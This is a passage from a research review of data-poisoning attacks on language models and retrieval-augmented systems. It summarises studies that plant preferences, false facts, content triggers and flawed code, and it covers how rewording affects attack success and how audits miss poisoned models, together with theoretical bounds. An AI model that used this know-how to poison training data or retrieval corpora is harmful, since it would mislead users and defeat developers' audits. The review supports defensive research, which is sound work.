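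The researchers used 50 pairs of products and 50 factual pairs. For each pair, GPT-4o wrote 50 questions, each with one answer that agreed with the attacker and one that didn't. The researchers used 40 of each pair's questions in the poisons and kept the other 10 for the test.

How much the test questions differed from the poisons depended on the type of pair. Two car makers can be compared on many points, so a poison might ask about roadside assistance and a test question about something else. The model then has to extend a preference to a new topic, not just to new wording. With a factual pair, such as which of two people was born first, the question stays the same and only the wording can vary. In both cases, the same model wrote the poisons and the test questions, which probably made the test questions more similar to the poisons than real users' questions would be.

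The attack counts as successful on a question x if

p(y⁺ | x) > p(y⁻ | x)

where p is the probability the chatbot assigns to an answer, y⁺ is the attacker's answer and y⁻ the opposite one. This is a lenient test, since the chatbot might in practice write neither sentence.

On the held-out questions, the poisoned chatbots preferred the attacker's answer more often than unpoisoned ones did, both for products and for facts. Zhang and colleagues give the increases only in a chart whose axis ends at 25 percentage points, so the effect was moderate. With the same budget, a backdoor that made the models write gibberish worked on up to 100% of prompts. The two attacks aim to produce very different behaviour, but the gap is consistent with a fixed trigger being easier to learn than a preference that has to hold across many questions. The researchers didn't report results on the 40 questions used in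 training, so we can't calculate how much weaker the attack is on new ones.

The 0.1% budget was also large in absolute terms. It came to 100 million tokens for at most 4,000 different questions, or at least 25,000 per question. If a question and its answer take up about 50 tokens, each pair must have appeared about 500 times to fill the budget.

The share of the data that is poisoned may not be the best measure of an attacker's effort. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that a backdoor's success depends mainly on the number of poisons. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) finds something similar with 1,500 poisons that teach a model to answer in German for the name Michael but not for control prompts. The highest success rate in each run was between 42% and 62%, however many clean examples the researchers added, up to 400,000. With only 500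 poisons, adding more clean examples weakened the attack.

Clean data can even help an attacker who wants to affect only one name. A small Gemma model needed about 50,000 poisoned examples to learn to treat Michael differently from the control prompts when it saw no clean data, but a few thousand could be enough when clean examples were included. The clean examples presumably teach the model which requests to answer normally.

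### Ten examples for a whole type of request

When the target is a type of request, the attacker can't count on a particular name appearing in it. Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) studied such attacks in *PoisonForge* on three writing tasks: a poem from a title, a story from a list of facts, and a longer story from a short summary. The attacker wanted the model to include a particular animal, place, person or year in its answer whenever it did the chosen task.

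The researchers fine-tuned 12 open models, with 2 to 32 billion weights, on 10 poisons and 1,000 clean examples from 20 other tasks. Each poison paired an ordinary request for the target task with an answer containing the attacker's content. They then tested the models on 500 new inputs per task.

In the poem task, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time against 11 of the 12 models in the most vulnerable of each model's 16 configurations, with a high of 91.5%. The exception, Mistral-7B, reached 57.1%. The configurations differed in the type of content, whether the content was one fixed item or any member of a category, and how often it appeared in each poison. The average success rate over all configurations and models was 38.8%. The attack succeeded less often in the other two tasks, with averages of 22.0% and 12.3%.

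An attacker who doesn't mind what the content is can succeed much more often than average. Poisons that each mentioned a year from the chosen category five times succeeded 77.9% of the time across the 12 models. The same design with people's names succeeded only 12.7% of the time, though repeating a single fixed name raised this to 50.4%. Repetition helped everywhere. With one fixed item, the average success rate was 57.7% for five mentions per poison and 26.0% for one.

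The results for years are good evidence that the models generalise. The 10 poisons contained only seven different years, but the models produced an average of 39, and 82% of the years they produced had not appeared in any poison. With names, the models mostly repeated the two or three they had seen most often. A model can evidently learn a rule from 10 examples if the category is well defined.

That is generalisation in the answers, but the requests were an easier test. The tasks come from a public collection in which each task has a written instruction and many inputs. A test request therefore combined the familiar instruction with a new title or a new list of facts, whereas users who wanted a poem would ask for it in their own words.

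The success rates also depend on how the victim trains. Most of the experiments used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of additional ones. When Sun and colleagues trained all the weights instead, average success dropped from 43.1% to 4.7%. Longer answers were also harder to poison. With one mention of a fixed item, the success rate fell from 33.7% for 100-word answers to 11.4% for 1,000-word answers.

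### The same request in other words

In *Localize-and-Detect*, a paper about auditing models for this kind of poisoning, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) give the most direct measurement of how much rewording a request weakens the attack. They fine-tuned 108 copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one for each combination of three target tasks, four types of content, three ways of planting it and three numbers of poisons (10, 30 or 50 among 1,000 clean examples). The tasks were to write a short verse, a long narrative from a list of facts, or the next turn in a conversation. The three ways of planting content were the fixed and category versions from *PoisonForge* and a complete sentence.

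The researchers first tested the models with the instruction used in the poisons. They then rewrote each instruction in three styles: a full rewording, a single sentence and a conversational request. No new version shared a four-word sequence with the original. They kept the inputs, such as the lists of facts, the same and didn't retrain the models.

The median success rate over the 108 models fell from 58.9% to 46.7%, and the number of models in which the attack succeeded at least 60% of the time fell from 52 to 36. The styles differed little, with medians of 46.7% for the full rewording, 43.3% for the single sentence and 50.0% for the conversational request. The tasks differed much more, as the table shows. The table's last column gives the number of models for which the audit identified the right task.

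| Target task (36 models each) | Median success, original | Median success, reworded | Attacks at 60% or more | Correct audit reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation turn | 61% | 64% | 21 → 21 | 28 → 23 |
| Verse | 79% | 53% | 27 → 13 | 26 → 11 |
| Long narrative | 15% | 13% | 4 → 2 | 1 → 0 |

Rewording the requests did not weaken the attacks on conversation, but it halved the number of strong attacks on verse. Most attacks on long narratives had already failed, so rewording could not weaken them much. The overall fall of 12 percentage points averages these very different cases, so it is a poor guide to any one of them.

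The paper doesn't explain why verse was affected most, but the length of the input may matter. In *PoisonForge*, inputs for the poem task averaged three words, so nearly the whole request was instruction, and a new instruction changed almost everything the model read. The verse task here appears to be the same one. If it is, the model had little besides the instruction to identify the task by. A request for the next turn in a conversation presumably includes some of the conversation, which stays the same when the instruction changes.

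New inputs seem to reduce the attack's success less than new instructions do. In the conversation task, the median success rate was 67% both on test inputs that had appeared in the poisons and on those that had not. None of the verse inputs had appeared in the poisons, so the fall from 79% with the original instruction to 53% with a new one came from the instruction alone.

The test's weak point is that it used only nine paraphrases, one per style and task, all written by Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea themselves. The 46.7% for full rewordings is based on three sentences, and one unlucky choice of words could account for much of the difference between verse and conversation. Dozens of paraphrases by people who didn't know the original would give a firmer estimate and show how much success varies with the wording.

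Some other attacks on text are less sensitive to wording. The attack in *CodePoisonRAG* (2026), which plants documents for a model to retrieve and does not change its training, worked for 79 of 85 original requests and 78 of 85 reworded ones.

### Rewording and the auditor

Neither the auditor nor the attacker knows what words the other will use. The audit in *Localize-and-Detect* compares a fine-tuned model with the original and picks the three tasks, from a list of 141, on which their predictions differ most. It then collects both models' responses to those tasks and raises an alarm if a string appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses and in none of the original's.

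With the poisons' own instructions, the audit named the right task for 55 of the 108 models, compared with 34 when the instructions were reworded. Much of this decline reflects weaker attacks, because a model that produces the planted content less often gives the auditor less to find. But the audit also missed a larger share of the attacks that still worked. It identified 42 of the 52 strong attacks (81%) before rewording and 25 of the 36 that remained strong (69%) afterward. In the conversation task, there were as many strong attacks as before, but the audit named the right task for five fewer models.

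A real auditor would not know the attacker's instruction, so the lower figures are probably more realistic. An audit that tries only one wording could also clear a model that misbehaves when users phrase the request differently.

Planted content can also appear in tasks the attacker didn't target. In *PoisonForge*, it appeared in only 0.47% of answers to other tasks on average. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, who used up to five times as many poisons, tested each of their models on 140 other tasks. The typical rate was again low, about 1%, but 23 of the 108 models produced the planted content in at least 60% of their responses to at least one other task. Sixteen of those 23 had been poisoned on verse writing, the task where rewording the request weakened the attack most. The attack could therefore miss a reworded request for a verse and still affect a different task, so the requests that led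 these models to produce planted content didn't match what a person would call requests for a verse.

### A false fact in ten question formats

A planted fact is a useful test of rewording because people can ask for it in many ways. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, studied *continual pretraining*, in which a developer trains a finished model further on new text. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on passages about 52 well-known facts. Some passages gave the right answer and others gave a plausible wrong one, for example that the rubber object in hockey is a ball.

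When 10% of the passages were false, the models gave the planted answer 5% to 9% of the time. At 50% the rate was 27% to 33%, and at 90% or more it exceeded 55%, peaking at about 64%. The abstract attributes the figure of over 55% to "moderate poisoning (50–100%)", but the results support it only for the top of that range. These shares of false passages are far larger than an attacker could normally achieve. The training text covered only the chosen facts, and the false version had to be about as common as the true one before it had much effect.

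The researchers asked about each fact in ten formats to test whether a false belief holds across wordings. The formats included a direct question, a paraphrase, a sentence to complete, a multiple-choice question, a true-or-false statement and a request for a one-word answer. The paper doesn't report a success rate for each format, and it gives only one worked example in full, the hockey question.

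In that example, the poisoned model mentioned a ball in five of the ten formats, including the direct question and the paraphrase. In four others it mentioned a disc, which is closer to the truth, and in the last it didn't answer. The planted answer didn't carry over to every format, but the comparison is rough because the model had given wrong answers in three of the formats before poisoning. For example, when asked to choose between a puck, a ball, a disc and a shuttlecock, it had answered "hockey stick".

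The model may also have seen the formats during training, since Churina and colleagues describe using the same variety of prompt formats to build the training text. If the poisons included them, the test would measure how evenly the model had learned from known formats, not how well the false fact carries over to unseen ones.

Their test in Russian is stricter, because a translated question shares almost no words with the English training text. As training went on, the models gave fewer correct answers in both languages. In English they moved towards the planted answer, while in Russian more of their answers matched neither the true fact nor the false one. The poison was therefore less successful in Russian at producing the error the attacker had chosen.

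The updated models also did worse on other tasks. The 7-billion-weight model's score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell from 0.58 to averages between 0.31 and 0.37 after the update, a drop that a developer would probably notice. Churina and colleagues attribute such losses mainly to the false statements, but their control casts some doubt on this, at least for the 3-billion-weight model. When they trained that model only on true statements, its score eventually fell by 0.15 to 0.17, about as much as the poisoned versions' scores fell, so the narrow training text may have caused most of the loss.

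### Several wordings for the same number of poisons

The text version of the rotating-car experiment would keep the number of poisons fixed, vary how many wordings they use, and test the model on new wordings. A brief search found no such experiment.

Each existing study tests only one number of known variants. Wallace and colleagues always crafted their concealed film poisons against 50 sentences, and Zhang, Rando and colleagues always used 40 questions per pair. In *Localize-and-Detect*, all the poisons for a task used the same instruction, so the attacker had only one known variant of the instruction. The loss on verse is thus comparable to what happens when an attacker has seen a car from only one side. It doesn't show how the same 10 to 50 poisons would have performed with several instructions.

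The results for images make it plausible that varying the wording would help, with the first few extra wordings helping most. But extra wordings, unlike extra photographs of the car, can use up the poison budget, because a poison that openly contains a request can contain only one wording of it. With 10 poisons and 10 wordings, each wording would appear once per pass through the data, which might be too little for the model to learn from.

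Concealed poisons avoid this trade-off. The known sentences are used to calculate the average loss and don't have to appear in the poisons, so an attacker could add more sentences without using up the budget. It would therefore make sense to test Wallace and colleagues' method for a gain like the one from extra views of a car, although its poisons are much weaker to begin with.

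## Documents planted for search: queries in other words

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program fetches documents that may help a language model answer a question. An attacker who can add a document to the collection may be able to change the answers. This differs from training-set poisoning because it leaves the training data and the model's weights unchanged. It is still a useful comparison because studies of planted documents often test the same query before and after rewording, which few studies of training-set poisoning do.

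The search uses an *embedding model*, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers, like the feature vector of an image. Texts with similar meanings should get similar vectors. The system computes the vector E(d) of every document d in advance. When a user types a query q, it computes E(q), ranks the documents by the cosine of the angle between E(q) and E(d), and passes the top k documents to the language model along with the query. For the attack to succeed, a planted document has to rank among the top k, and the language model then has to base its answer on that document rather than on the genuine ones. The wording of the query can affect both steps.

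### Code with a planted flaw

*CodePoisonRAG* studies systems that fetch existing code to help a model write new code. The researchers planted 85 snippets in a collection of 12,053 genuine ones, one for each programming task they expected users to request. Each snippet performed its task but contained a chosen security flaw. The attack succeeded if the snippet reached the top three results and the model's own code had the same flaw.

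In tests on Code Llama 13B, an open model from 2023, the attack succeeded 79 times with the original queries and 78 times with paraphrased ones. Paraphrasing lowered the mean cosine similarity between a query and its planted snippet from 0.7722 to 0.7237, but all 85 snippets stayed in the top three. With paraphrased queries, the attack failed on at least two tasks where it had previously succeeded and succeeded on at least one where it had previously failed.

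The model would have made some of these errors anyway. When the researchers replaced the flawed snippets with sound versions, it still wrote the chosen flaw in 25 of the 85 tasks. A difference of one success is also small compared with the uncertainty in judging the code. On another model's outputs, the main judge, a language model, counted 80% as successes, while a second judge counted all of them.

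The original wording also had little advantage over other wordings, because the attacker knows the task but not necessarily how users will phrase it, and doesn't optimise the snippet for a particular query. A planted snippet is much less likely to be retrieved for a new task than for a new wording of the same task. On 50 requests from another benchmark, with the same kinds of flaw but different tasks, a planted snippet reached the top three results eight times and the attack succeeded six times.

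### One document for many possible questions

*MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who has seen none of the users' queries. The attacker chooses a fact to falsify, and a language model writes questions that six kinds of people, from novices to experts, might ask about it. The attacker then revises a false document to make it persuasive and, on average, similar to those questions.

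This resembles averaging over known views of a car, because if all the vectors have length 1, raising the average similarity to the question vectors is the same as raising the similarity to their mean. As with the cars, a good fit to the mean doesn't guarantee success on every question.

The main test of rewording used BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with a collection of about 40,000 documents. In each of 1,000 trials, the researchers added one false document and asked a BioASQ question that the attacker had not used. The system fetched five documents, and GPT-4o mini wrote the answer. The researchers then repeated the test with paraphrased questions.

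They compared MIRAGE with six other attacks, all adapted to use the same synthetic questions. The simplest, from *PoisonedRAG* (2024), puts an expected question into the document. Corpus poisoning, from *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (2023), changes individual words to bring the document's vector closer to those of the questions. PARADOX imitates whatever makes a genuine document easy to find, and prompt injection plants instructions for the model.

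The paper's success rates, including the fall from 78.34% to 75.10% for MIRAGE, appear to count only the trials in which the system fetched the false document. Multiplying them by the retrieval rates gives the success rate across all trials, shown in the last column. All figures are percentages, with the original questions first and the reworded questions second.

| Attack | Document fetched | Success when fetched | Success in all trials |
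|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | 75.7 → 74.3 | 78.34 → 75.10 | 59.3 → 55.8 |
| PoisonedRAG | 69.6 → 68.9 | 56.32 → 55.01 | 39.2 → 37.9 |
| PARADOX | 38.8 → 37.1 | 64.95 → 62.80 | 25.2 → 23.3 |
| Corpus poisoning | 66.0 → 63.7 | 37.58 → 31.55 | 24.8 → 20.1 |
| Prompt injection | 59.6 → 58.7 | 38.93 → 37.31 | 23.2 → 21.9 |

The remaining two attacks, GCG and DIGA, never succeeded with either wording.

Chen, He and colleagues credit MIRAGE's robustness to its preparation for many kinds of question. The table gives little support for this, because three of the four other attacks lost fewer percentage points than MIRAGE did. All five attacks had the same synthetic questions, so the comparison can't show how an attack prepared for only one question would have done. It also can't show how much not knowing the query weakens an attack, since even the original questions were new to the attacker.

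A separate test gives better evidence that preparation helps. In a version of the attack without the step that makes the document persuasive, writing the questions from six points of view raised the retrieval rate from 74.2% to 80.3%. Adding more than about three questions per point of view made little difference. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, likewise found that preparing for several paraphrases of a query restored retrieval on paraphrases held out for the test.

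Making one document cover several facts lowers the attack's success rate far more than rewording the query does. When a single false document had to work for questions about any of the facts in its source, the system fetched it in 40.2% of trials, and the attack succeeded in 46.77% of those. The attack therefore succeeded in about 19% of all trials, compared with 59% when the document was about one fact.

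### Documents written for one exact query

*Hidden in the Metadata* (Edemacu and Shokri, 2026) comes closer to measuring how much less effective an attack is when a query's wording differs from the wording the attacker knew. The attacker plants false image captions, each written for the exact text of one query. Edemacu and Shokri tested four retrievers and two answering models on two datasets, with 230 and 2,511 queries, and then paraphrased the queries without changing the captions.

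Retrieval of the planted captions changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. Across the 16 combinations of dataset, retriever and model, the success rate fell by 2.5 points on average. The largest fall was from 91.6% to 87.1%, and in one combination the rate rose by half a point.

These success rates may overstate how well the attack worked, because an answer counted as a success if it appeared in the planted caption, apparently even if the system had not fetched that caption. With one retriever, the system fetched the planted captions for only 11.4% of queries, but the reported success rate was 25.4%, so some of those successes were probably coincidences.

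Other attacks are more sensitive to wording. In *Confundo* (2026), paraphrasing the question lowered the success rate from 88% to 81% with one answering model. *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) tested an attack on questions about pictures, using five paraphrases of each question with the same picture. The retrieval rate fell from 97% to 79% and the success rate from 94% to 74%. A second version of the attack, called dirty-label, kept a retrieval rate of 100%, and its success rate fell by at most three percentage points.

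Rewording the query can also help the attacker. In one set of results in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), paraphrasing lowered one attack's success by 19 points and raised another's by 17. The drops of one to four points in the larger studies are therefore typical of the attacks they tested, but not a general rule.

A planted document can also affect queries that differ in more than wording from those it was written for. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) reports that a document written for one query often affected three to five related ones. In *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024), the attacker targeted all queries about a concept but knew only some of them in advance. Some of the attack's successes were on queries that resembled the known ones, but it also worked on the 30% that differed most from them.

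### Why rewording matters less here

The losses are mostly smaller than the 12-point drop in median success rate that new instructions caused in fine-tuned language models. A likely reason is that embedding models give similar vectors to different wordings of a question. For the BioASQ questions, Chen, He and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.82 between a question and the synthetic questions about the same fact, compared with 0.43 for the most similar set about another fact.

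*Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* (2026) compares four retrievers on 12 search tasks. Their robustness differed mainly for synonym swaps and inserted adversarial words, and less for paraphrasing.

The claim that training produces this closeness in the retrievers under attack is an inference. Some embedding models learn from paraphrases directly. *Open Question Answering with Weakly Supervised Embedding Models* (2014) describes an early one trained partly on pairs of reworded questions, and *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022), a survey, covers later methods that add altered queries to the training data. Other models may learn this closeness indirectly, from different questions paired with the same document. Neither *CodePoisonRAG* nor *MIRAGE* tests how the retriever's training affects the attack.

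A document that is close to one wording of a query can't be far from a similar wording. If the angle between the two queries is α and the document is at an angle β from the first, its angle from the second is at most α + β. The fall in mean similarity in *CodePoisonRAG* corresponds to a change from about 39 degrees to about 44. But closeness between paraphrases doesn't by itself bring a document close to either of them. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) points out that a model that groups paraphrases need not put a question near its answer.

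The attacker can afford some loss of similarity because the document only has to stay in the top k. Let s be its similarity to the original query and c that of the kth-best genuine document. The system fetches the planted document if s is greater than c. If rewording lowers s by a and c by b, the document stays in the top k as long as

s − c > a − b

A new wording that moves the query away from the planted document may also move it away from genuine documents on the same subject, and b then cancels part of a. In *CodePoisonRAG*, a averaged about 0.05, and no planted snippet dropped out of the top three. The paper doesn't give b or c, so the size of the attacker's margin is unknown. A second program also re-ranked the results, so which snippets reached the model did not depend on similarity alone.

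Once the system has fetched the document, the model receives the same false text however the user phrased the question. A fine-tuned model has no such text in its context, so the user's words have to bring out whatever it learned from the poisons. This difference probably matters a good deal, but this is also an inference, since none of these studies compares the two attacks on the same questions.

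The small loss seems to come mostly from the answering step. In the *MIRAGE* test, rewording reduced the number of fetched documents by 14 in 1,000 trials. At the original success rate, that would have meant about 11 fewer successes for the attacker, but there were 35 fewer. The captions of Edemacu and Shokri follow the same pattern, with almost unchanged retrieval and slightly lower success.

Rewording a query affects ordinary search results more than it affects these attacks. In *Hybrid Retrieval for COVID-19 Literature* (2026), conversational wording lowered the ranking quality of the top ten results from an embedding-based search by 11.6% and semi-technical wording lowered it by 9.9%, while a list of keywords raised it by 3.0%. In an example from *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval Pipelines with Query Variation Generators* (2021), changing "define visceral" to "what is visceral"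 reduced retrieval effectiveness by 38%. Such scores depend on where all the relevant documents rank, whereas the attacker needs only one place near the top.

The source of the paraphrases may matter more. A language model wrote those in the *MIRAGE* test, and people may reword questions less predictably. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) found that human rewordings lowered a system's accuracy on one dataset from 37.6% to 17.9%, while a machine-made change to the questions' readability lowered it only to 35%. That experiment included no planted documents, and a question that makes the right document harder to find could help or hurt the attacker. Testing planted documents with questions that people had reworded would show which.

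## What knowing the exact input is worth in learning theory

In the experiments with cars and birds, an attacker who lacked the exact photograph still had other photographs of the same target. Learning theorists have compared the two extremes, an attacker who sees the test input before corrupting the training data and one who knows nothing about it.

### Two adversaries

The theory mostly concerns classification into two classes. A *learner* is any procedure that takes n labelled examples and returns a rule for labelling new inputs. The examples and the test input are drawn independently from the same distribution. An *adversary* may replace up to a fraction η of the examples with any others, including wrongly labelled ones. The *error rate* is the probability, over the draw of the examples and the test input, that the learner mislabels the test input after the adversary makes the most damaging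 replacements allowed.

An *instance-targeted* adversary sees the training examples and the test input before changing any examples, whereas a *non-targeted* adversary must make its changes before seeing the test input. The fairest comparison is with the *nasty* adversary, a non-targeted adversary who sees the whole training set and chooses which examples to corrupt. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) contrasts the nasty adversary with a *malicious* one, who can replace only randomly selected examples.

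The results also depend on the class of rules considered, such as all straight-line boundaries. In the *realisable* case, some rule in the class fits perfectly. The *agnostic* case drops that assumption, and theorists then measure the *excess error*, which is how much the learner's error exceeds that of the best rule in the class. The *VC dimension* d measures how flexible the class is by the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible combination. Straight lines in a plane can split three points in all eight ways but can't split any four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3.

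### The rates when some rule fits perfectly

Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) proved in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* that, in the realisable case, the best achievable error against an instance-targeted adversary is of order dη. One learner keeps its error below 42dη on every distribution. Against any learner, the adversary can force an error of at least dη/32 or 1%, whichever is smaller, on some distribution. Both bounds hold whenever the sample is large enough for the adversary to change at least one example, so collecting more data doesn't remove the factor d.

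Against a nasty adversary, the best achievable error is of order η. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, credits this result to Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, who introduced nasty noise in 2002. They showed that a learner can reach an error of about 2η by choosing the rule with the fewest errors on the training data, and that no learner returning a deterministic rule can do better. *Learning Geometric Concepts with Nasty Noise* (2017) gives the same order. Here d affects how many examples the learner needs, but not the error it can eventually reach.

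The true rule disagrees with the corrupted data on at most ηn examples, so the rule with the fewest errors does too. On the original data, the chosen rule can therefore be wrong on at most ηn of the examples the adversary left alone, plus the ηn it replaced, which is a share of at most 2η. With enough data, the error rate on new inputs is also at most about 2η. Blanc proves that a learner can lower this to 1.5η by returning a rule that answers some inputs at random, and to η if it also knows the distribution of the inputs.

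With d = 10 and η = 0.1%, the two rates are 1% and 0.1%, up to constants. The constants matter a lot at this scale. Hanneke and colleagues didn't try to optimise theirs, which place the instance-targeted error anywhere between 0.03% and 42%.

### Where the factor d comes from

Suppose only ten different inputs occur and the class allows any labelling of them, so d = 10. One input is very common, and each of the other nine makes up 0.16% of the data. Hanneke and colleagues prove their lower bound with a class like this, though the numbers here are only illustrative. In 50,000 examples, each rare input appears about 80 times. An adversary with η = 0.1% can change 50 examples.

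Consider a learner that gives each input its most frequent label. The instance-targeted adversary knows the test input, so whenever a rare one comes up, it can relabel 50 of that input's 80 copies and make the learner get it wrong. The error rate is therefore about 9 × 0.16% = 1.44%. The nasty adversary also has 50 changes but must make them before the test input arrives. That is enough to change the majority label of one rare input but not two, so the error rate is 0.16%. The two rates differ by a factor of nine, or d − 1.

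A cleverer learner can't avoid the problem. The instance-targeted adversary can relabel a random half of the copies, leaving 40 with each label. The training data would then look the same whichever label was correct, and the other inputs give no clue, so the learner will be wrong half the time. Its error rate is still 0.72%. If each rare input made up just under 2η of the data, the most this budget can neutralise, the minimum error for any learner in a large sample would be close to (d − 1)η, or 0.9%.

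Hanneke and colleagues show that the error need not grow beyond order dη by dividing the training set into about 7ηn blocks, training a separate rule on each and taking a majority vote. In the example, this gives 350 blocks of about 143 examples each, and 50 changes can reach at most 50 blocks. Allowing for rounding, the adversary never reaches more than a sixth of the blocks. If fewer than another sixth of the rules would have been wrong without the attack, fewer than a third of the votes are wrong and the majority is right. A suitable learning method trained on a block of this size errs with probability at most 7dη, so the chance that a sixth or more of the rules are wrong without the attack is at most six times that, or 42dη. Smaller blocks would produce worse rules, while larger blocks would mean fewer rules, so the adversary could reach a larger share of them.

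### When no rule fits perfectly

Hanneke and colleagues study the agnostic case using a game with a coin of unknown bias. The learner sees n tosses and predicts the next one. The adversary knows how that next toss will land and may change up to ηn of the n tosses the learner sees.

Suppose a learner sees 50,000 tosses of a fair coin and predicts the side that came up more often. The number of heads typically differs from 25,000 by about 112. An adversary who can change 250 tosses, or 0.5%, can therefore tip the majority to the wrong side and make the learner wrong about 99% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

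Every deterministic learner has this weakness. As the coin's bias goes from 0 to 1, the learner's probability of predicting heads must pass through one half. At that point, almost every sequence of tosses is within roughly √n changes of one that leads to the opposite prediction, so the share of tosses the adversary needs to change shrinks towards zero as the data grow. The weakness matters less when the best rule is rarely wrong. Hanneke and colleagues give a deterministic learner whose error is at most a constant times the best rule's error, plus a constant times dη.

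*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) showed that a learner can avoid this problem by randomising. The best achievable excess error is then of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. With d = 10 and η = 0.1%, this is 10%, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

In the coin game, the learner only needs to pick about 1/η tosses at random and predict their majority. With η = 0.1%, it picks 1,000 tosses, and the adversary has changed about one of them on average. A single toss can decide the majority only if the count is nearly tied, which has a probability of order 1/√1,000 = √η, or about 3%. An estimate of the coin's bias from 1,000 tosses also has an error of that order.

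No learner can do much better. Let F(p) be the probability that the learner predicts heads after seeing clean tosses of a coin with bias p. A good learner must mostly predict tails when p = ½ − √η and mostly predict heads when p = ½ + √η. Between these two values there are about 1/√η steps of length 2η, so F must rise by order √η on at least one of them. The adversary chooses a coin whose bias p is in the middle of that step. If the coming toss is heads, the adversary alters the data to look like tosses with bias p − η, and if it is tails, p + η. Either change alters a share of about η of the tosses and raises the learner's error by order √η.

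With d coins, each appears in only n/d examples. An adversary who makes all its changes to the coin in question can change a share dη of its tosses, so √η becomes √(dη). The adversary also has to draw the coins' biases independently, or the learner could infer one coin's bias from the others.

For other classes, the learner of Chornomaz and colleagues picks a rule at random, with a probability that falls exponentially as the rule's training error rises. Changing a share η of the data changes each rule's training error by at most η, so the probabilities change only slightly. Differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect an output, uses the same mechanism.

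### When the adversary sees the random bits

Knowing the learner's random choices in advance need not help an adversary, even though the adversary then seems to face a deterministic learner again. Chornomaz and colleagues prove this by showing how to convert any randomised learner into one that does at least as well against an adversary who sees its random bits as the original did against one who doesn't.

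The new learner draws a single random number r between 0 and 1. It computes the probability A that the original learner would answer "1" for the test input, given the training data, and answers "1" exactly when r ≤ A. Suppose the right answer is "0" and the adversary can raise A to at most 30%. An adversary who doesn't know r raises A to 30% and succeeds 30% of the time. One who knows r succeeds only when r ≤ 30%, which also happens 30% of the time. Knowing r therefore lets the adversary predict whether the attack will work, but doesn't raise its success rate. The attack on deterministic learners fails here because the adversary would have to choose a coin that exploits this particular r, and the coin is fixed before the learner draws r.

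### An attacker who knows the car but not the photograph

The attacker in the averaged objective knows a distribution of variants, which puts them between the two adversaries. Jagielski and colleagues similarly place their subpopulation attacks between ordinary targeted attacks, where the group contains a single input, and availability attacks, where it contains every input. They also prove that models based on local decisions, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers, are inherently vulnerable, but this result doesn't give an error rate for the best possible learner. Two literature searches found no theorem that gives such a rate for an adversary who knows only the distribution of variants.

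The ten-input class suggests that a theorem of this kind would have to account for how the labels of the possible test inputs are related and how many copies of those inputs the learner has. Suppose the adversary learns only which group of three rare inputs the test input will come from. If the three labels are unrelated, 50 changes can overturn only one of them, and the error rate falls from 1.44% to 0.48%. If the three must share a label, as photographs of one car do, the learner can pool their 240 copies, and 50 changes are too few to mislead it on any of them. But if the three had only 80 copies in total, 50 changes would mislead it on all three, and the adversary would lose nothing by not knowing which one was coming.

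An attacker who doesn't know the variant could therefore lose anything from none to all of the advantage. The loss depends on how closely the learner links the variants and how much clean data it has about them, and the VC dimension by itself doesn't capture either factor. The earlier shared-gradient calculation used the cosine between gradients to describe how closely the variants are linked, but that is a heuristic for a single training step and doesn't give an error rate.

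The closest result is a theorem of Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*. Take any deterministic learner and any undesirable property that its model has with probability δ when all m training examples are clean. An adversary can raise that probability to at least 1 − γ by replacing at most

√( m · ln( 1/(δγ) ) )

examples, all with correctly labelled ones. The property can involve a whole distribution of variants. It could be, for instance, that the model gives the attacker's label to at least a share r of a group, which is how *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* defines success.

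With m = 50,000 and γ = 1%, an attacker needs to replace at most 679 training examples, or 1.4% of the training set, to cause a failure that clean data produce 1% of the time. For a failure that clean data produce once in a million times, the attacker needs at most 960 replacements, or 1.9%. Clean data presumably produce a model that misclassifies most photographs of a car much less often than one that misclassifies a particular photograph, but by this formula the attacker may not need many more poisons to cause the rarer failure.

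This result is encouraging for the attacker, but it has limits. The theorem doesn't apply if clean data never produce the failure, because δ is then zero. It also requires the attacker to see the entire training set and be free to replace any part of it. The proof shows that suitable replacements exist but doesn't give a practical way to find them.

### Why the rates don't predict attacks on neural networks

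An error rate of 1% in these theorems means that the adversary succeeds on 1% of randomly drawn test inputs. The experiments instead measure success on targets that the attacker or experimenter has chosen. An attack could work every time on a particular car even if very few other inputs were vulnerable.

The rates also describe the best possible learner on the worst possible distribution. A neural network trained in the usual way has no special protection against poisoning and may do much worse than the best learner, but real photographs may be much easier to learn from than the worst distribution. The first difference would raise the error and the second would lower it, and the theorems don't show which effect is larger.

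For realistic models, the bounds are usually too loose to be useful. The last layer that Shafahi and colleagues attacked with a single poison is a linear rule on 2,048 numbers, so its VC dimension d is 2,049. The poison made η about 0.06%, which puts dη above 1. The upper bound of 42dη then exceeds 100%, and the lower bound guarantees only that the adversary can force an error of 1% on some distribution, even though the attack never failed. When the victim trains all the layers, it adjusts far more weights, so the upper bound is likely to be even less informative.

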